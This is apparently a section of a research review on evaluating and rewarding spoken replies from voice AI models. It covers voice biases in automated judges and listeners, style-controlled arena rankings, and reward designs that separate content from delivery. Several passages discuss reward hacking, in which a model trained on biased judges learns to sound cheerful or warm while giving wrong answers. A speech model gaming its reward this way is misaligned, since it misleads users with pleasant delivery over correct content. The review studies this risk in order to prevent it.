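A judge that misses the user's mood can still respond to the voice of the reply. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, by Huo, Mehta and colleagues, used recordings of ten people saying the same 20 sentences in different emotional tones. It paired each emotional version with the neutral one, and also tested clips that differed only in volume. The table shows how often judges and listeners preferred the altered clip for naturalness and speech quality, with ties counted as half.

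| Altered clip | Five judges (average) | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |
| Louder by 6 decibels | 58% | 61% |

Judges and listeners both favoured louder speech and disfavoured sad speech. Three of the five judges also significantly favoured happy speech over neutral, while listeners leaned towards neutral, though not significantly. The listeners heard only 15 of the 200 happy pairs, so the choice of sentences may account for some of the difference. Acted happiness may also sound out of place in an ordinary sentence. The listeners' result doesn't contradict the finding that people would rather talk to an agent with more varied pitch, because these listeners were not choosing someone to talk to.

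The judges' explanations do little to reveal such biases. The explanations from UniSRM that the researchers checked never mentioned volume, although volume had changed its choices. Another judge was trained on the naturalness ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected for *SpeechJudge*. It gave a neutral reading 9 points and the same speaker's sad reading 2, calling the sad one flat and robotic. It may have learned this preference from the annotators, whose instructions favoured expressive speech. But two Gemini models without that training also preferred neutral speech to sad speech, so the ratings may not be the cause.

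A judge trained on people's preferences may not reproduce them accurately. The trained judge in *SpeechCritic* (2026) called a tie on audio faults in 88% of comparisons, about as often as people did, but it rarely called one on emotion or timing. If a model were trained with a reward based on such a judge, differences that most people consider unimportant could consistently shape its behavior.

An automated judge that ignores how a reply sounds avoids the listeners' bias, but it can't reward a reply for speaking calmly to a distressed caller. Training the judge on listeners' votes lets it reward good delivery, but it may also learn to favour a pleasant voice over a better answer.

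A judge could also have both weaknesses, rewarding cheerful replies while missing the user's mood. Training a model on that judge's scores would make it cheerful in every situation, which is the error in meaning (c), and would encourage reward hacking. Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured happy speech in one audit, and Gemini 3 Pro was close to chance on multi-turn items in the other. The audits tested different versions on different tasks, so no single judge has yet shown both weaknesses.

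### Judges' scores for content

Testing for meaning (b), in which the voice makes an answer seem better than it is, requires a judge to score the content. Broukhim and colleagues had models from three families score their 200 replies ten times as text and ten times as audio. The table shows how far the models' average scores exceeded those given by the people in the original conversations.

| Rater | Text | Audio |
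|---|---|---|
| New human raters | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 3.9 | 17.4 |

All three judges scored replies 7 to 14 points higher as audio than as text, so they share the listeners' tendency to rate spoken answers higher. The cause could still differ, since a model may extract less detail from sound than from text, or may have learned the tendency from human ratings. GPT-4o's text and audio scores also came from separate versions of the model.

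The judges' average scores for the audio replies correlated with the listeners' averages at 0.70 to 0.72. A perfect judge would reach only about 0.9, because an average of nine listeners is imprecise. All these replies had the same voice, so the judges and listeners were mostly agreeing about the content of the answers.

Based on Gemini's ratings of the other voices, people may have scored the same answers higher in Chatterbox and lower in "Serena" than in "af_heart". The same calculation with Qwen's ratings gives the same order, with differences of about 3 and 4 points. This makes it somewhat more plausible that voice affected people's content scores, although the voices could also have influenced Qwen's ratings, as they could Gemini's.

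Broukhim and colleagues suggest using automated judges to decide how many people should rate each pair of replies. When a judge's scores for the two replies were far apart, one person's ratings picked the same winner as the whole panel's 76–78% of the time, compared with 49–52% when the scores were close. Collecting fewer ratings for pairs with far-apart scores would save money. But if judges and listeners share a bias, both may clearly favor the wrong reply, and the developer would then collect the fewest ratings for the pairs that most need checking.

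No published test appears to vary only the warmth of the voice and record an automated judge's score for the reply's content. The voices in Broukhim and colleagues' study also differ in speaker, pitch and pace, and the comparison of happy and neutral recordings was about speech quality. Such a test would be easier with automated judges than with people, because a judge can score the same wrong answer in a warm voice and a flat one with no memory of the first trial, so the first score won't affect the second.

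## How can delivery and content be measured and rewarded separately?

The surest way to keep differences in voice from affecting listeners' preferences is to give both replies the same voice, as Broukhim and colleagues did. If listeners then consistently prefer one reply, they must be responding to its words or to how well those words suit being spoken. But developers learn nothing about delivery this way. The method also suits speech-to-speech models poorly, because re-recording a model's words in a standard voice discards the speech that users will hear.

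Most developers want good answers and good voices, so they need to measure each separately. They can keep the two apart when they collect ratings, write the questions, analyse the votes and train the model.

### Collecting the ratings

Each way of collecting ratings removes one source of confusion and leaves others.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice for both replies | Differences between voices | Wording that suits speech better | Any information about delivery |
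| Several voices per system | The luck of picking one good or bad voice | Systems whose voices are all more appealing | More recordings and votes |
| Voices of the same gender | Preferences for male or female voices | Differences in warmth, pace and accent | Fewer possible pairs |
| Both play orders | The average advantage of coming first or second | Order effects in single votes | At least two listeners per pair |
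| Content rated from the transcript | The voice's influence on that rating | Anything that only the tone conveys | Extra reading time |

Using one voice may also make the answers harder to tell apart. In a follow-up experiment, Broukhim and colleagues let listeners hear the earlier conversation as well as the replies. When each speaker in that conversation had a distinct voice, listeners who chose a winner scored the two replies 12.9 points further apart than when everyone had the same voice. Some people in the one-voice group hardly distinguished between any replies, so the true effect may be smaller.

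Developers can't apply a fixed correction for play order, because the direction of its effect varies between studies. Broukhim and colleagues' participants scored the second reply 2.6 points higher, while Voice Showdown's users slightly favoured the one they heard first. Girard and colleagues played every pair in both orders to different listeners, which balances the effect on average. Their statistical model also estimates each listener's tendency to pick the first or second clip. Broukhim and colleagues recommend sliders over simple votes, since an analyst can subtract an order effect from a score but not from a single choice.

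Listeners also need to hear enough of the answer to judge it. Broukhim and colleagues required listeners to play each reply to the end before they could skip or replay, whereas Voice Showdown requires only three seconds of listening. In 23% of trials, listeners replayed the first reply after hearing the second.

Raters who judge content from a transcript can't be influenced by the voice. If they then hear the recording and rate the content again, the change in their ratings measures the effect of listening. This method probably understates the effect, because someone who has already read an answer doesn't depend on the voice to follow it and may stick to the original rating. Using separate groups of readers and listeners avoids this problem. At Broukhim and colleagues' rates of pay, a reader costs about 26 cents per pair and a listener about 45 cents.

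Transcripts are better for judging accuracy than length. In Cho and colleagues' study, listeners found too much information in answers that readers accepted, so a developer who relied only on readers would favour replies that are tiresome to hear.

Any design needs more than one rater per pair, because only about 31% of the variation in individual listeners' scores reflected differences between the replies. For scores averaged over nine listeners, the figure was 81%. Broukhim and colleagues suggest three or four raters for moderate reliability, which triples or quadruples the cost of rating each pair.

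### Why separate questions are not enough

A developer could ask whether a reply's statements are true, whether the reply would help the caller, and whether its delivery suits the situation, instead of asking which reply is better. The voice can reasonably affect how helpful a reply is, but not whether its statements are true.

A halo effect can persist even when listeners rate delivery and content separately. They hear the whole reply before rating either, so the voice may already have influenced their opinion of the content. This could explain why Broukhim and colleagues' listeners gave higher content scores when they gave higher audio scores, even though each had its own slider.

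Liking an answer can raise a listener's audio score as well as their content score. Subtracting whatever part of the content score the audio score predicts, in order to remove the halo, could therefore also remove part of the listener's real opinion of the content. It would be safer to base the correction on an average of other people's audio scores.

Developers can also ask a different group of listeners each question, as McAleer and colleagues did, but three questions then require three times as many people. The voice can still directly affect an accuracy rating. Telling listeners to ignore the voice is unlikely to help much, since a warning did little to help people who rated job candidates.

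Some content can be checked without asking listeners. When a voice agent has to make a booking, Artificial Analysis counts the task as successful only if the agent took every required final action with the correct details and no unintended ones. For factual answers, a developer could have experts check each statement against a source, although this is slow and doesn't work for open-ended conversation.

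Developers who convert slider scores into votes need a lower cutoff for ties among listeners than among readers. When participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study chose a winner, the median gap in scores was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. Treating any gap below 25 points as a tie would therefore erase more than half of the listeners' choices but fewer than half of the readers'. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the scores as they are.

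### Adjusting the votes

When the votes are already in, analysts can try to remove the influence of style statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this approach, called style control, to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare written replies. It adds features of the replies to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁φ₁ + γ₂φ₂ + …).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each φ is the difference between the replies on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Fitting all the βs and γs together gives βs that estimate how the models would compare if their replies were equal on every listed feature.

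LMSYS calculated the length difference, φ, as (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) and then rescaled it. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. The length coefficient was 0.249, so a reply one unit longer on this scale would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. No formatting feature had a coefficient above 0.031. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th.

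Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets out the version of this formula that Voice Showdown uses. The main voice ranking controls for play order, and a second version also controls for length and formatting. Gosai and colleagues report these coefficients for spoken replies, and for a separate ranking in which users speak but read the replies:

| Feature | Spoken replies | Written replies |
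|---|---|---|
| Play order or position | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Formatting | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Length | Positive, no figure given | Positive, no figure given |

An order coefficient of 0.05 would give the first of two equal replies about 51% of the votes. Users can't hear formatting such as bold type, so the formatting coefficient shows that some of them judge spoken replies partly by reading the transcript.

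With these controls, Grok Voice rises from 1024 points to 1093 and overtakes Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio, which rises from 1060 to 1075. Both gain because Scale fixes Qwen 3 Omni's score at 1000 and measures the other models against it. Gosai and colleagues attribute Grok's gain almost entirely to the length of its replies.

Voice Showdown's published controls adjust for bullet points, which users can't hear, but not for any prosodic features, such as pitch, pace or pauses. Software could measure these in every recording, and Girard and colleagues have already added seven such features to a Bradley–Terry model.

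This requires each system to vary in how it sounds. If one system always used a warm voice and another always used a flat one, the formula could not separate the appeal of warmth from the strength of the first system. With several voices per system, analysts can compare each system's results across its own voices. Voice Showdown covers 52 combinations of model and voice, so it could probably support this comparison.

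### The danger of controlling for quality

Controlling for delivery can discount qualities that users were right to value. Suppose a voice agent stresses the gate number in a flight announcement and pauses before the departure time. Callers may prefer it because they can remember the details. If an analyst controls for emphasis and pauses, the agent loses credit for being easier to use.

A feature's coefficient can also include the effect of something nobody measured. Let b be the direct effect of a lively voice on votes, and suppose that livelier replies also tend to have better content, worth k on the same scale. The fitted coefficient for liveliness would then be roughly b + k, so controlling for liveliness would remove some credit for better answers along with the appeal of the voice. In Girard and colleagues' experiment, k was zero by design because both clips had the same words, but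 analysts can't assume that in an arena where the answers differ.

LMSYS gives a similar warning about length, because a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. On Scale AI's written leaderboard, users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd place to 7th. But reasoning versions of Claude also won more often on difficult prompts, so the control may have removed some credit for better answers.

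Publishing both rankings, as Scale does, is better than replacing one with the other. The unadjusted ranking shows which assistants people choose, and comparing it with the adjusted one shows how much that order depends on the listed features.

### Separate pairs for words and sound

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork if they create the training pairs themselves. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, built one set of pairs to improve a model's words and three to improve its speech. They relied on splitting the probability of a spoken reply into two parts:

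log π(reply) ≈ log P(words) + log P(speech given those words).

For the content pairs, a language model scored ten candidate texts, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted only the probability of the words. For the delivery pairs, the preferred and rejected recordings had identical text, so neither could win by being more accurate, and DPO adjusted only the probability of the speech.

The delivery pairs covered audio quality, intelligibility and emotion. For audio quality, the researchers used UTMOS, which predicts how natural speech will sound, to choose the best and worst of ten recordings. For emotion, they compared each recording with the person's reply in the original telephone conversation and chose the most and least similar.

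| Training pairs | UTMOS score | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 6.1% |
| Only the quality being tested | 3.06 | 3.3% |
| Content, audio quality and intelligibility | 2.85 | 1.0% |
| All four sets | 2.85 | 1.7% |

The second row combines two models, one trained only on audio quality and the other only on intelligibility. Training on several sets together kept most of the gain in audio quality and reduced word errors further. Content did not get worse, but the model's emotional tone became less like that of human speakers when all four sets were combined.

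When recordings share the same text, a preference between them must concern delivery, but it may not be a good preference. The higher UTMOS score reported by Arora and colleagues doesn't establish that people would like the voice more, since UTMOS predicted listeners' choices poorly in Girard and colleagues' experiment. Votes from listeners would be more convincing, but having people compare ten recordings of every candidate text would be expensive.

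Chen and colleagues also use separate training methods. They use preferences to improve the words and teach the voice mainly by having the model imitate good speech. They reduce the influence of preferences further when the candidate replies score about the same or none of them is good. This protects the voice from noisy rewards, but the model can learn only the kinds of delivery in the examples.

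### Combining the scores

Even with separate scores for content and delivery, a developer has to decide whether a good voice can make up for a bad answer. The table compares three rules for combining the two scores. The tiered scores run from 1 to 5, and the others from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Weighted average, equal weights | Tiered score | Both must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good content, fitting voice | 1 | 5 | 1 |
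| Good content, unsuitable voice | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Bad content, fitting voice | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad content, unsuitable voice | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the weighted average, a fitting voice can add as much to the reward as good content. The tiered score rewards delivery only if the content is acceptable. If both must pass, a good answer in an unsuitable voice gets no more reward than a bad answer, so training doesn't favor the good answer.

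In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the tiered scores to train an audio judge. GPT-4 wrote several replies to each user, and speech software voiced them. The judge's scores were correct for 91.5% of test dialogues, compared with 55.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they built it on. On 120 real conversations between people and voice assistants, the figures were 80.8% and 51.7%.

The bad content in the training data was wrong and irrelevant to what the user had said, so these results don't show that the judge would catch a wrong drug dose in an otherwise sensible answer. Ji and colleagues tested WavReward only as a judge, so it is unclear whether a speech model trained on its scores would give better answers.

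*EchoChat* uses a weighted average. To train the reward model, the researchers created answers ranging from harmful to fully supportive and added recordings in unsuitable tones, such as an excited reply to an unhappy user. The dialogue model's replies scored 9.26 out of 10, versus 8.49 for a version trained without this reward.

The researchers did not compare separate scores with a single overall score, so the result doesn't show how much the separation contributed. They also combined the content and voice scores before training, so the words and sound of each reply received the same reward. "Content" here meant mainly empathy and appropriateness, and the tests did not measure factual accuracy.

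The same work contains an idea that could improve the weighted average. In scoring the model's reasoning, the researchers give no credit for later steps unless the earlier ones reach a minimum standard. A developer could apply the same gate to delivery:

reward = w_c × content + w_d × delivery, with w_d set to 0 if content is below the minimum.

With equal weights, a bad answer would then earn almost nothing even in a fitting voice, while a good answer would still earn 0.5 in an unsuitable one. The gate depends on the content score, so a bad answer can still pass if a judge hears the reply and overrates the answer because of the voice. The judge should therefore score content from the transcript where possible.

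*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) applies the stricter rule that both must pass, but to content and turn timing rather than content and voice. The argument is that users consider a conversation bad if either fails badly. The rule is reasonable for an assistant that constantly interrupts, but it seems too harsh for one that gives the right answer in a slightly dull voice.

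### When tone is part of the reply

Delivery and content can't be fully separated, because tone carries meaning in speech. "That must have been a long day" can sound kind or sarcastic, and a transcript doesn't show which. Ji and colleagues describe a user who comes home exhausted and gets a cheerful, mocking reply. A judge that reads only the words could miss the problem. A flat reply to a distressed caller is also worse, even if every word is right, so listeners who mark it down are not biased.

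This is a good reason to keep delivery in the reward, but not to reward warmth in every situation. A grieving caller needs a warm voice, but a caller with a stolen bank card needs a brisk one.

| Caller | Delivery | Score for warmth | Score for fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grieving | Warm | 1 | 1 |
| Grieving | Brisk | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen card | Warm | 1 | 0 |
| Stolen card | Brisk | 0 | 1 |

An assistant that is always warm averages 1 for warmth but only 0.5 for fit, while one that adapts to the caller averages 0.5 for warmth and 1 for fit. Training on the warmth score would therefore favour the assistant that ignores the situation.

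A developer can test whether an assistant's delivery fits the user's tone by adapting the paired items in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, where the user says the same words in two tones. The assistant would hear both versions and earn credit only if its delivery suited each one, so an assistant that always used the same tone would fail, however pleasant it sounded.

Someone still has to decide which delivery fits. Arora and colleagues used the original human speaker as the standard, but a person chatting on the telephone may not sound the way an assistant should. The clashes in *EchoChat*'s training data are easier to agree on, but a reward model that learns only from obvious clashes may not detect a voice that is slightly too sympathetic. A panel of likely users could judge the subtler cases, and the developer could accept more than one delivery where panel members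 disagree.

### A protocol for 200 prompts

The following test combines several of these designs to measure how much warmth shifts votes away from correct answers, and whether listeners want warmth in general or only where it fits.

1. A panel chooses 200 prompts, 100 where a warm delivery suits the caller and 100 where a plain one does.
2. For each prompt, the developer writes a correct answer and one of similar length with a factual error. Nine readers compare each pair of transcripts, to check that at least some people notice the error.
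3. A TTS system records both answers in a warm and a plain delivery of the same voice, which makes 800 recordings. Different prompts use different voices.
4. Listeners hear the correct and the wrong answer to a prompt and vote for the assistant they would rather use. Each of the four combinations of delivery gets eight votes per prompt, four in each play order. No listener hears the same prompt twice.

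This makes 6,400 votes, or 1,600 for each combination. At Broukhim and colleagues' pace and pay, the listeners would cost about $2,900 and the readers about $470. If each listener judged 20 pairs, the developer would need 320 listeners.

Suppose the correct answer won these shares of the votes. The numbers are invented.

| | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer, plain** | 69% | 55% |
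| **Correct answer, warm** | 80% | 69% |

When both answers have the same delivery, 69% of votes go to the correct one. This figure measures how well listeners choose the right answer when delivery favors neither. If it were 69% with two plain voices but only 60% with two warm ones, warmth would be making listeners worse at noticing errors or less concerned about them.

When only the wrong answer is warm, it gets 45% of the votes instead of 31%. These votes could teach a reward model to prefer a wrong answer that sounds warm. When only the correct answer is warm, its share rises to 80%, so a developer who tested only this combination would overestimate how well listeners spot errors.

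In the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.6 for warmth, so warmth would count three-quarters as much as correctness. To learn whether listeners believed the wrong answer, the developer would still need a separate group to rate the accuracy of single recordings.

The developer could build a content reward for training from the votes between answers with the same delivery. A delivery reward would need additional votes between the warm and plain recordings of the same answer.

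The developer should also make a separate table for each kind of prompt. If warmth wins votes equally in both, listeners favour it even where the panel thought it unsuitable, which is meaning (c). If warmth gains 0.6 where it fits and loses 0.6 where it doesn't, listeners are responding to the situation. In a combined table, those opposite effects would nearly cancel. The correct answer would get 68% or 69% of the votes in every cell, and delivery would appear not to matter.
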